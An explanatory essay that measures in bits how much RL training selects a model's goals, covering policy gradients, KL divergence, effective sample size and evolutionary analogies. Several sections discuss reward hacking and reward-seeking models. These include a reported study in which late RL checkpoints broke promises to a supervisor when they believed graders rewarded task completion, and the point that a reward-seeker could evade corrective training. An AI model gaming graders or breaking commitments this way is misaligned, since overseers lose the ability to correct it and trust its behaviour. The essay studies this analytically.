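# How many bits of selection training applies to a model's goals

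## What it means to ask how strongly training selects a model's goals

Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. People who predict the goals of such systems usually reason that because training rewarded a certain result, the model will come to have that result as a goal. Whether this inference holds depends on how much information the training signal carries and what that information is about. Both can be measured in bits, the unit used in information theory.

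Suppose a developer trains a coding model by giving it programming problems, running automatic tests on every program it writes, and rewarding it when the tests pass. After enough training, its programs pass nearly all the tests. The model might want to help the person who asked for the program, to make the tests pass, or to get a high score from whatever is grading it, which it does by passing tests. As long as the tests are accurate, all three motives lead to the same programs and earn the same reward, so a developer who looks only at programs and rewards cannot tell which motive the model has.

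### The stages of training, and the signal in each

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. It takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

In pretraining, the model predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. The training program calculates how much a tiny increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss. The list of these slopes is the gradient. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process on the next batch of text.

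Fine-tuning on demonstrations applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller dataset of requests paired with replies that people wrote as examples of good work. Each token of a reply still provides a training signal. The demonstrations show the model what a good reply looks like, but usually not why the demonstrator wrote it that way.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, which a grader scores. For code and mathematics, the grader can be a set of tests or a known answer. Where no automatic check exists, people compare outputs and a second network learns to predict their verdicts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes this method as learning a reward function from users' feedback, then training a policy (the RL word for a system that chooses actions) to do well on it. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026), by the research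 group Geodesic, gives the usual order of training as pretraining, midtraining (roughly, more prediction on selected material), fine-tuning as a warm start, then heavy RL. The base model for any stage is the model as it stands before that stage.

In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of tokens attempting a hard problem and receive only a single number as feedback. Ord (2025), in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimated that this reduces what a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

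The commonest way to turn that number into weight changes is the policy gradient, a family of methods that raise the probability of sampled actions in proportion to how much better than average they scored. In its simplest form, an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$ changes the weights $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R-\bar R)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $R$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar R$ the average reward over attempts at the same problem, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the model's probability of writing $y$, and $\eta$ a small step size. Suppose the coding model makes eight attempts and two pass, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The average is 0.25, so the gradient term is multiplied by +0.75 for each passing program and −0.25 for each failing one. The gradient term is the direction of weight change that makes that exact program more probable, and the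 reward affects only the size and sign of the step. If all eight programs pass, every factor is zero and the weights don't change, regardless of the motives that produced the programs.

### Reward, behaviour and motivation

Reward is a number that the training program computes, and in most set-ups the model never receives it as an input. Behaviour is what the model writes or does. A motivation, or goal, is an internal disposition that makes a model favour actions it expects to bring about some result. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay that uses a similar definition, counts even the aim of closing an open bracket in code. A model can have motivations in this sense without any long-term plan. The term is used to predict the model's decisions and doesn't imply that each motivation is a distinct part of the network.

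Reward-seeking is a motivation in which the model reasons about how a grader will judge it and acts to score well. A model can also score well without this motivation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that habitually marks difficult tests as "skip", which is cheating, though the model may never represent the reward process at all. A reward-seeker can write impeccable code as long as doing so earns a high score.

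The term "reward hacking" adds to the confusion because it covers both exploiting a flawed training reward and cheating on a task that the prompt describes. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) separates the two and points out that a model can learn to cheat even when it is trained with perfectly accurate outcome labels. So cheating alone is weak evidence about which motive training produced.

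### Turner's argument and the main reply

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues against the idea that an agent trained by RL will, more or less by definition, come to want reward. Such an agent, a "reward optimizer", would reliably prefer reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

Turner's running example is a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts trash in a can. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the update strengthens dispositions such as "if there is trash in view, grab it". It strengthens thoughts about reward only if they were already helping to drive the action. Turner sees no more reason for an untrained robot in a blue room to start out thinking "this will bring reward" than "this will make the wall blue". A robot that later works out what the button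 does has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press the button, and less trash would end up in the can.

Turner argues that selection for high reward is equally strong selection for whatever always accompanies reward. He is answering the objection that training, because it selects for high reward, must select for agents that pursue it. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches the goal, and the goal is the only red object around, the same pressure favours agents that head for red objects. He adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it, though this comparison has its own difficulties.

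Turner has since narrowed the argument. In November 2022, he withdrew the statement that reward reinforces the computations that precede it, saying it was not true in general. He replaced it with the claim that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and thereby shapes the network's computations. In a September 2023 note, he limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, such as PPO and REINFORCE, which learn what to do directly, without planning over an explicit model of the environment. He also expected capable agents to care about reward somewhat, as a secondary value.

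The main reply starts from cases where reward diverges from the things that usually accompany it. When the grader is wrong, a system that understands its situation can score higher by doing whatever will score well than by doing the task, and gradient descent tends towards what scores higher. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that, in the coding case, a model that cares only about passing correct tests forgoes the reward for passing erroneous ones. This is a real reason to expect some drift towards reward-seeking, though the model must first stumble on the higher-scoring behaviour. The same essay observes that many current models probably finish RL without learning certain hacks that the reward would in theory favour, because they never tried them.

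Language models also differ from Turner's robot in a way that probably weakens his argument more. They have read about reinforcement learning before their own begins, so training may be able to strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner acknowledged in 2022 that he had not analysed what pretraining changes. He also holds that the most direct route to a reward optimizer begins with an agent that already considers reward when making decisions.

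Much of the disagreement depends on what the training problems contain. Suppose a small network is trained by policy gradient to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. It learns to pull left, and continues to do so if the rewards are swapped after training. Now suppose a network with memory receives a record of its recent rewards, and the rewards are swapped repeatedly during training. This network can learn to change levers after a few failures, and will keep doing so with its weights frozen. Policy gradient training can produce either result. Always pulling left and pulling whichever lever gives reward are equally rewarded while the levers stay fixed, but only the second keeps being rewarded once they are swapped. Turner is right that reward does not become the goal by definition. How often real training distinguishes between such behaviors is an empirical question,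 and the answer can be measured in bits.

### Counting in bits

A bit is the information in an answer that cuts the possibilities in half. Twenty yes-or-no answers that each halve the remaining possibilities single out one item among $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. An answer carries less information the more likely it was beforehand. A "yes" that was 90% likely carries $\log_2(1/0.9)$, or about 0.15 bits, and a "yes" that was certain carries none.

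Bits also measure selection. Suppose that of three million candidate coding models, a million want to help the user, a million want tests to pass and a million want a high score. One in every thousand models with each motive is skilled enough to pass the tests. Discarding the rest leaves three thousand models, a thousandfold reduction, or about ten bits of selection. A thousand models with each motive remain, so all ten bits were for skill, and the proportions of the motives did not change.

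If training adds one problem with a faulty test that rejects correct code, and the models that want to help submit the correct program anyway, they fail, while the rest pass by writing whatever the test accepts. Two thousand models remain. This selection provides only $\log_2(3/2)$, about 0.58 bits, but all of it is discriminating information, meaning information that favours one motivation over another. It also removes the motive the developer wanted, and it does not separate the models that want tests to pass from those that want a high score.

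The prior is the distribution over candidates before the selection in question, which here is the make-up of the pool before the cut. Selection that does not discriminate between sorts of candidate leaves the prior unchanged. If the three million had included 2.9 million helpers and 50,000 of each other sort, accurate tests would have left 2,900 helpers and 50 of each other sort.

Training changes one network through many small steps rather than selecting among finished models, and the learning procedure can favor one solution over another even when both fit the training signal equally well. This preference is called inductive bias. The appendices to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* give a hypothetical example in which a trainer rewards a model for approaching red objects, but it approaches purple ones instead because that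 is more natural for gradient descent. We need not expect that particular bias, but some biases have theoretical support. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend to RL a mathematical theory of learning as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, which predicts that learning starts from simple policies. This prediction is of limited use for motivations, since it is hard to say whether "help the user" or "get a high score" is simpler for a network that already has both concepts.

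When several motivations would earn the same reward throughout training, the reward doesn't determine which one the model ends up with, so the goal depends on the prior and the inductive bias. Such underdetermination is a common problem in machine learning. A well-known pneumonia classifier learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray, because on its training images that worked about as well as recognising the disease.

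Answering this question requires estimating how many bits of selection training applies in total and how many of those bits discriminate between motivations. For a real network, estimating the total takes more than simple counting. The main tools are KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and effective sample size, which is the number of clean, independent observations that a noisy set is worth. If the total is small, the trained model keeps most of the base model's dispositions. If the total is large, training can transform the model's abilities and still leave its motives largely determined by the prior, if nearly all the bits selected for success rather than for particular motives.

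### Why the answer matters outside training

Motives that lead to the same behavior on the training problems can lead to different behavior elsewhere. For example, the coding model might be asked to write a program in a setting with no tests and no grader. A model that wants to help still has the same reason to work carefully. One that wants tests to pass has no tests to pass, though it may write some easy ones and pass those. Even people who study the question are unsure what a reward-seeking model would do, but it might behave as though somebody could still be grading it.

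Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such a divergence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. They took checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from a run of RL on OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They then fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on fabricated documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. Late in the RL run, the copy taught that graders reward completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy taught that graders reward honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

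The comparison is imperfect, because on the early checkpoint both sets of documents pushed promise-breaking well below its usual rate, probably by making honesty more prominent in general. Højmark and colleagues also confine their claims to the kinds of task they tested. A model that is sensitive to a grader's preferences is not necessarily Turner's reward optimizer, since it might please graders for the sake of some other end. But the late checkpoint's honesty clearly depended on what it believed about the grader, and a training run in which the grader rewarded honesty would not have revealed that. Developers usually respond to a misplaced goal by adding training problems on which that goal fails. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work on a reward-seeker, which can also earn full reward on the new problems by correctly predicting what the grader wants.

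## Measuring selection in bits and in effective sample size

Counting survivors works when a process starts with a known pool and discards part of it. But training makes some outputs a little more likely and others a little less, so a measure of selection has to account for partial changes as well as outright rejection. It also needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters more than the choice of formula.

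### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that needs only a ranking of the possible outcomes and a probability for each. Take the outcome that a process achieved, find the share of all outcomes that rank at least as high, and take the negative logarithm:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

Here $P$ describes what would happen without optimisation. If eight outcomes are equally likely, reaching the second best counts as $-\log_2(2/8)$, or 2 bits. Each further bit halves the probability of doing at least as well by chance.

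Measuring optimisation power requires knowing how outcomes are ranked. Suppose thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence. If a mind wanted exactly that sequence, the result is worth thirty bits, but anyone could claim afterwards that any sequence was wanted. Yudkowsky's answer is that an observer has to use some of the evidence to infer what the mind prefers, and can credit it with power only if those preferences then predict something further. In training, the developer supplies the ranking through the reward, so optimisation power measures how well a model scores, whatever its motive.

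One reader of the essay objected to the words "at least as good". If any real optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result worth 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 tries. Choosing between two explanations requires a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the actual result is under each. Another reader complained that the measure ignores the number of trials, so a program found at the first attempt scores the same as one found at the millionth. Yudkowsky treats effort as a separate quantity, which seems right here because the question is how far training moves a model, regardless of the effort involved.

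### KL divergence and best-of-n sampling

Optimisation power scores a single outcome. A language model is a distribution over texts, and KL divergence compares whole distributions. With $p$ for the distribution before selection and $q$ for the one after,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log_2\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The logarithm is the number of times selection has doubled the probability of the output $y$, and the sum averages this number over the new distribution. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A filter that keeps a fraction $f$ of the outputs multiplies the probability of each one it keeps by $1/f$, so its KL divergence is $\log_2(1/f)$ bits, the same result as simple counting.

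The two measures come apart on best-of-n sampling, where a model writes $n$ answers to the same prompt, a reward function scores them and only the best one is kept. Take $n = 16$. The winner ranks first among sixteen, so its optimisation power is $-\log_2(1/16)$, or 4 bits. The usual formula for the KL divergence gives less:

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n} = 2.77 - 0.94 = 1.84 \text{ nats} = 2.65 \text{ bits}.$$

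The missing bits are lost because many winners rank below the very top of the base model's answers. Let $u$ be the share of the base model's answers that a given answer beats. Under the base model, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$ draws, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ draws may be the winner and the other $n-1$ must all rank below it. With $n = 16$, answers near $u = 1$ become sixteen times as likely, which is 4 bits, but the increase is smaller for winners further down. The average of $\ln u$ over winners is $-1/n$, so the average of $\ln(n u^{n-1})$ is $(n-1)/n$ nats less than $\ln n$. A filter that accepted only the top sixteenth of the base model's answers would score 4 bits on both measures, whereas the best of sixteen draws falls in that top sixteenth only about 64% of the time.

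(Even the 4 bits depend on the comparison. If one ranks the winner against everything the base model might have written, and not just against its fifteen rivals, the average optimisation power comes to about 4.9 bits, because exceptional answers occasionally turn up and count for a lot.)

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which many papers had taken to be exact, is only an upper bound. Its simplest counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. However many samples one draws, selection can at most raise the probability of the good output from one half to nearly 1, which is worth 1 bit. The formula gives 2.65 bits at $n = 16$ and grows without limit as $n$ increases. It is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to be drawn twice. If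 no single output has a probability above $\delta$ and no two outputs have the same reward, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. For long replies, each with less than one chance in a million of appearing word for word, that is under 0.0005 nats at $n = 16$.

Pass-or-fail tests violate the condition about ties because every passing program earns the same reward. In the earlier example, a quarter of the coding model's programs passed. Choosing at random among those programs leaves their relative proportions unchanged, so selection by these tests can't exceed $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits per problem, however long or varied the programs are. Best-of-16 reaches 1.90 bits.

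Developers often build KL divergence into the training objective by having the model maximize its reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times its divergence from a reference model. The optimal solution multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. As Beirami and colleagues explain, developers want the divergence small because a model that has moved little keeps most of the reference model's capabilities. It probably keeps most of the reference model's other dispositions too, at least on the prompts where the divergence was measured.

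Still, a divergence between outputs is a poor measure of a change in goals. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to open every reply with a sentence that the base model would have used once in a million replies. The divergence is then 20 bits per reply, or 20,000 bits over a thousand replies, even though the model's goals may not have changed. And a model with zero divergence on every training prompt could still behave differently from the base model on other prompts.

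Things are tidier when the distribution is over candidate models instead of outputs. If each candidate has a motive $m$ and a level of skill $s$, the divergence splits exactly in two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(m,s)\,\|\,p(m,s)\big) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(m)\,\|\,p(m)\big) + \sum_m q(m)\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(s\mid m)\,\|\,p(s\mid m)\big).$$

The first term on the right measures the shift in the mix of motives, and the second measures the shift in skill among candidates with the same motive. In the pool of three million models from the previous section, accurate tests did not change the mix of motives, so all ten bits were in the second term. The faulty test then added 0.58 bits, all in the first term. Neither term can be negative, so the total is an upper bound on how far selection has shifted the motives, though the bound is useful only when the total is small.

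### Effective sample size

*Selection As Noisy Channel*, an essay on natural selection and information theory, starts from an equation that covers every process described so far. Selection gives each type $i$ a weight $w_i$ and rescales:

$$q_i = p_i \cdot \frac{w_i}{\bar w}.$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average weight under the old distribution. The equation is also Bayes' theorem, with the old distribution as the prior and the weights as the likelihoods. A hard filter uses weights of 0 and 1, and the optimum of training with a KL penalty has weights of $e^{r/\beta}$.

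Now suppose somebody has $n$ samples from the old distribution and a weight for each. A few heavy samples may dominate the rest, so the collection is worth fewer than $n$ equally weighted samples. The usual formula for how many is

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Equal weights give $n$, and a single overwhelming weight gives 1. The formula comes from asking how reliable a weighted average is. If the weights have nothing to do with the trait being averaged, the variance of the weighted average equals that of a plain average over ESS samples. (The effective population size of genetics is a different quantity, which governs random drift.)

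For a hard filter that passes a fraction $f$, the sum of the weights and the sum of their squares are both $nf$, so the effective sample size (ESS) is also $nf$, the number of survivors. The filter's bits of selection, $\log_2(1/f)$, therefore equal $\log_2(n/\mathrm{ESS})$.

Softer weights give a different answer. Take 1,000 samples, of which 900 have weight 1 and 100 have weight 9. The weights sum to 1,800 and their squares to 9,000, so the effective sample size is 360, and $\log_2(1000/360)$ is 1.47 bits. The KL divergence is only 0.74 bits. The reason is that $n/\mathrm{ESS}$ estimates the average of $q/p$ over the new distribution, and its logarithm is a relative of KL divergence called the Rényi divergence of order 2:

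$$\log_2\frac{n}{\mathrm{ESS}} \;\approx\; D_2(q\,\|\,p) = \log_2 \sum_y q(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)} \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p).$$

KL divergence is the average of $\log(q/p)$, while the order-2 version is the logarithm of the average of $q/p$, which is never smaller. The two are equal only when selection multiplies the probability of every surviving output by the same factor, as a hard filter does.

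| Selection process | Optimisation power | KL divergence | $\log_2(n/\mathrm{ESS})$, many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the top sixteenth | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Best of 16, no ties | 4 | 2.65 | 3.05 |
| Best of 16, pass or fail, a quarter passing | 2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |

These differences are small enough that any of the measures will do for rough purposes. Estimating effective sample size is a bigger problem. It can't fall below 1, so $n$ samples can't give an estimate above $\log_2 n$ bits, which is about ten bits for a thousand samples. If selection strongly favours an output that the old distribution produces once in a million tries, a thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimated number of bits will be far too low. This happens because the largest weights dominate the formula, and a small sample is most likely to miss those. The formula also corrects only for uneven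 weights, not for noise or correlation between observations, which make the observations even less informative.

Effective sample size helps show how far chance can shift traits unrelated to reward, which a count of bits does not. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on a thousand weighted attempts with an effective sample size of 30, and half of the base model's attempts have some stylistic habit unrelated to reward. The habit's share among the weighted attempts will typically be off by about nine percentage points in either direction by chance, and the model will learn the distorted share. Strong selection from a small pool therefore changes traits that nobody selected for. A motive could drift in the same way if it showed up in the attempts but was unrelated to reward.

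### Selection done and information received

Ten fair coins thrown together have a 1 in 1,024 chance of all landing heads, so a person who gets them all to show heads has achieved 10 bits of optimisation. She could do it by pure selection, throwing all ten until they all land heads, which takes 1,024 throws on average. If she can see the coins, she can turn over the tails. If she can pick them up and place them however she likes, she can do it without looking. All three methods produce the same result, but they require different amounts of information about how the coins landed.

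Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a theorem about this. They measure disorder by entropy, written $H$, which is 10 bits for ten fair coins and zero once their state is certain. A controller that acts without observing the system is "open-loop", and one that acts on what it observes is "closed-loop". With $X$ for the starting state of the system and $C$ for the controller's state, the theorem is

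$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C).$$

The left side is the entropy that the observing controller removes. The first term on the right is the most entropy that any blind controller could remove. The mutual information, $I(X;C)$, is the number of bits that the controller's state carries about the system. So each bit the controller observes lets it remove at most one more bit of entropy than the best blind controller could.

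If a person can only turn a coin over or leave it, the blind term is zero, because turning over a random coin gives another random coin. If she sees six of the ten coins, she can set those six, and the other four stay random. Touchette and Lloyd give a one-coin version of this example. They add that she would need no information if she could take an action that leads from different starting states to the same final state. Laying a coin down heads up is such an action.

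Touchette and Lloyd's proof, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, considers one action at a time. In the cases where an observing controller takes a particular action, it does exactly what a blind controller would do if it started from those cases and always took that action, so it removes at most the blind maximum of entropy from them. Averaging over actions gives $H(X\mid C) - H(X'\mid C) \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max}$, where $X'$ is the final state. Observation had already reduced the uncertainty about the initial state from $H(X)$ to $H(X\mid C)$, a fall of exactly $I(X;C)$. Adding the two reductions and using the fact that $H(X')$ is at least $H(X'\mid C)$ gives the theorem.

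The blind maximum is taken over every possible starting distribution. *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of the theorem, illustrates why with a game in which the controller guesses a hidden string of five bits. A correct guess resets the string to 00000, and a wrong one replaces it with a random other string. When the string is only moderately uncertain at the start, a blind guesser usually increases its entropy, which counts as a negative reduction. A controller that sees the whole string removes all the entropy. If both start from the same distribution, the sighted controller's advantage over the blind one is larger than the information it observed, and the inequality fails. The inequality holds once the blind controller may also start from a string that is certain, where its reduction is zero.

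The bound can also be loose. In a variant of the game where a wrong guess leaves the string unchanged, a controller that sees four of the five bits can reduce the entropy from 5 bits to 2.83. A blind controller can remove at most 1 bit here, so the theorem implies that the controller used at least 1.17 bits of information, when it used 4. The theorem also doesn't account for whether the final state is good, since always ending with ten tails lowers entropy as much as always ending with ten heads.

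John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked the related question of how many bits of optimisation one bit of observation can unlock, and conjectured that the answer was one. He measured optimisation by giving a system a random goal and counting how many bits an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome. This measures control over which outcome occurs, not merely how narrow the range of outcomes is. Building on other people's suggestions, Wentworth then found a counterexample, a channel that carries a million-bit message if the sender supplies the right 50-bit password and carries nothing otherwise. A sender who has to guess the password succeeds once in $2^{50}$ tries, and so transmits about a billionth of a bit on average. A sender who has seen the password transmits the full million bits, so 50 bits of observation unlock a million bits of control.

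This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem's blind maximum includes the case where the password is fixed and known, so it already counts the million bits. Some readers replied that locks are special and that building one takes a lot of optimising. The discussion did not establish a general limit. One argument is that an extra bit can at most roughly double what was possible before, since a system could guess that bit and be right half the time. But with a single coin that can only be turned over, observing one bit raises control from zero bits to one, which is more than double.

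The password case suggests that a small amount of feedback in training need not mean a small change in behaviour. A few bits may be enough to settle which kind of writer a base model imitates by default, because pretraining has already taught it to imitate many kinds. But a few bits can't reliably distinguish among thousands of motives, even if they change the model's behaviour a lot.

### The choice of candidate set

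All of these measures compare a result with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose the coding model, after training, reliably passes the tests on some problem with a 100-token program. The number of bits of optimisation this represents depends on the set of candidates one starts from.

One possible starting set is the output of networks with random weights. Such a network gives every token about the same probability. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, or $2^{16}$, each 100-token program has a probability of $2^{-1600}$. If $2^{200}$ programs would pass, the chance of a pass is $2^{-1400}$, so a pass counts as 1,400 bits of selection. The number of passing programs is invented, but the total stays enormous for any realistic figure. If the starting set is samples from the base model, a quarter of which pass, the same result counts as 2 bits. If it is the list of three motivations from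 the earlier example, the result counts as 0 bits, because a skilled model with any of them would pass.

Each of these counts is calculated correctly. The 1,398-bit difference between the first and second comes from pretraining, which taught the model to write programs at all. But the third count is easy to manipulate. If we add 61 silly motivations to the list, such as wanting to write nothing or wanting the tests to fail, then 3 of 64 candidates pass and the result becomes 4.4 bits, even though training hasn't changed.

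One might conclude that the number means nothing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several proposals, assumes a default distribution over what would happen if the optimiser were absent or took some default action. A reader objected that finding this distribution "is the entire problem". Getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so choosing the right default for each place requires already knowing how hard the task is there, which the measure was supposed to show.

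Most proposed improvements address a different problem, which is how to count the size of an improvement as well as its rank. One idea in *Towards Measures of Optimisation* is to replace the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved with the share of expected value that those outcomes contribute, measured upwards from the worst outcome. The score then depends on what counts as the worst outcome, even if that outcome has zero probability. The worse that outcome is, the closer the score comes to plain optimisation power, which ignores the size of improvements. Another idea is to convert values into code lengths, but then doubling every value doubles the number of bits without changing any preference. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) defines a measure relative to a known utility function or a class of utility functions, but someone still has to supply the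 class.

A better reply to the objection is that some comparisons depend less on the candidate set, or not at all. Three of the motivations on the list pass the accurate tests and two pass the faulty one, so the faulty test applies $\log_2(3/2)$, or 0.58, bits more selection. This difference is the same whether the list has 3 candidates or 64, because the length of the list cancels and the silly motivations fail both tests. But the difference does change if "wanting to help" is split into four varieties that all fail the faulty test. Six candidates then pass the accurate tests and two pass the faulty one, which raises the difference to 1.58 bits.

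Likelihood ratios survive the splitting as well. By the reweighting equation, the ratio between any two candidates A and B changes according to

$$\frac{q_A}{q_B} = \frac{p_A}{p_B}\cdot\frac{w_A}{w_B}.$$

The average weight $\bar w$, the only term that depended on the other candidates, has dropped out. Suppose that on a problem with a faulty test, a model whose goal is to make tests pass writes the accepted program 80% of the time, and a model whose goal is to help writes it 10% of the time. Rewarding that program favours the first goal over the second by 8 to 1, or 3 bits, regardless of the other candidates. If the second goal started out eight times as common as the first, one such problem would make them equally common.

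The likelihood ratio is therefore the natural unit for information that discriminates between motives, and the base model is the natural starting point for the total, since a developer can draw samples from it and count. But computing the ratio requires a description of each motive precise enough to predict how often a model with that motive would earn the reward, and for real motives in real networks those predictions are mostly guesses. Judging which motive is more likely also requires the prior odds $p_A/p_B$, and the comparison can only include motives that somebody has thought to write down.

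## Limits on selection known from evolution

Geneticists have measured selection in bits to work out whether natural selection could have produced complicated organisms in the time available. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that the same genes would come together by chance. He showed that a species gains information in proportion to the reproduction it loses while better genes replace worse ones. Using his estimate of that loss, he calculated a rate of about 0.29 bits per generation and a total of around $10^8$ bits since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago.

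### What it costs to spread a variant

In 1957, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane worked out how much selection it takes to replace one gene variant with another. Suppose a fraction $p$ of a population carries a variant, and carriers leave $1+s$ offspring for every one that non-carriers leave. Selection follows the reweighting rule from the previous section, which has the form of Bayes' rule, with offspring numbers as the weights. After one generation, the carriers' share becomes $p(1+s)/(1+sp)$, a rise of about $sp(1-p)$ when $s$ is small.

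Until everyone carries the variant, the population reproduces less than it could. The shortfall each generation, which geneticists call the load, is about $s(1-p)$. Haldane added it up from the starting frequency $p_0$ until the variant is fixed, meaning that everyone has it:

$$C \approx \int_{p_0}^{1} \frac{s(1-p)}{s\,p(1-p)}\,dp = \int_{p_0}^{1}\frac{dp}{p} = -\ln p_0.$$

The total amount of selection needed to spread a variant through a population doesn't depend on the variant's advantage $s$. A variant that starts in one individual in 10,000 needs 9.2 nats, or 13.3 bits. With a 1% advantage it takes about 1,850 generations to go from 0.01% of the population to 99.99%, and with a 10% advantage about 190. In both cases, the offspring lost to selection total about nine times the size of the population. Sexual reproduction and dominance change the figure somewhat. The amount of selection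 also equals the KL divergence between the final population and the original one.

The divergence produced by a single generation is $\mathbb{E}_q[\ln w]-\ln\bar w$, where $w$ is fitness and $q$ the distribution after selection. When differences in fitness are small, the first term exceeds the old average of $\ln w$ by about its variance, and the second exceeds it by about half its variance. That leaves

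$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln w).$$

If half a population leaves 10% more offspring than the other half, one generation of selection applies about 0.0016 bits. This is roughly half the variance in relative fitness, converted from nats to bits. Under R. A. Fisher's 1930 theorem, selection raises average fitness at a rate equal to the full variance in fitness. *Selection As Noisy Channel* points out that the theorem covers only selection's own contribution, so average fitness can still fall if the environment gets worse.

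These per-generation figures add up to much less than the total. For a variant with a 1% advantage, they sum to only about 0.005 nats over its whole rise, while the population moves 9.2 nats. KL divergence grows with the square of a small shift, so a hundred small shifts in the same direction produce about ten thousand times the divergence of one. Adding up the divergences of individual training updates could underestimate the total in the same way.

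### Drift

Haldane's calculation assumes a population large enough for chance to average out. In a finite population, some individuals leave more offspring than others through luck, so the shares of different variants change randomly, which is called drift. In the standard model, the type of each of $N_e$ offspring is chosen at random, with probabilities equal to the shares expected from selection alone. A variant with expected share $q$ therefore ends up with a share whose variance is $q(1-q)/N_e$. The effective population size, $N_e$, is the size of an idealised population that would drift as much as the real one.

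When $N_e s$, the effective population size times the selective advantage, is well below 1, chance mostly decides which variant wins. For example, if two variants start out equally common in a population with $N_e = 1{,}000$ and one has an advantage of 0.01%, then $N_e s$ is 0.1 and the better variant wins only about 52.5% of the time. With an advantage of 1%, $N_e s$ is 10 and the better variant loses about once in 22,000 tries.

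*Selection As Noisy Channel* treats each generation as a message sent over a noisy line. Selection's shift in frequency is the signal and drift is the noise. The square of their ratio is about $N_e\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln w)$, and Shannon's formula for a line with Gaussian noise then gives a capacity of

$$\tfrac12\ln\big(1+N_e\,\mathrm{Var}(\ln w)\big)\ \text{nats per generation}.$$

The formula assumes that the noise is Gaussian and doesn't depend on the signal. This is reasonable for variants at intermediate frequencies but wrong at frequencies near 0 or 1, where drift shrinks toward zero. The formula also leaves out sexual recombination. With $N_e = 10{,}000$ and a 1% advantage for half the population, it gives a capacity of about 0.16 bits.

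The essay places the boundary between neutral and selected variants at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, which is misleading. In the example just given, the ratio is 0.25, yet $N_e s$ is 100 and the better variant is almost certain to win. Selection favors the same variant every generation, while drift changes direction at random, so an effect too small to notice in one generation can still determine the outcome over hundreds.

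### The published speed limits

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first published in 1995. If each mating pair has $n$ offspring on average, the species can gain at most about $\log_2(n/2)$ bits per generation over the long run. He counts information in observable traits, so a species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown. He concedes his proof was not rigorous. The limit allows short-term exceptions. If moles had lost their eyes because one gene switched off the whole plan for building them, their descendants could regain eyes within a few generations.

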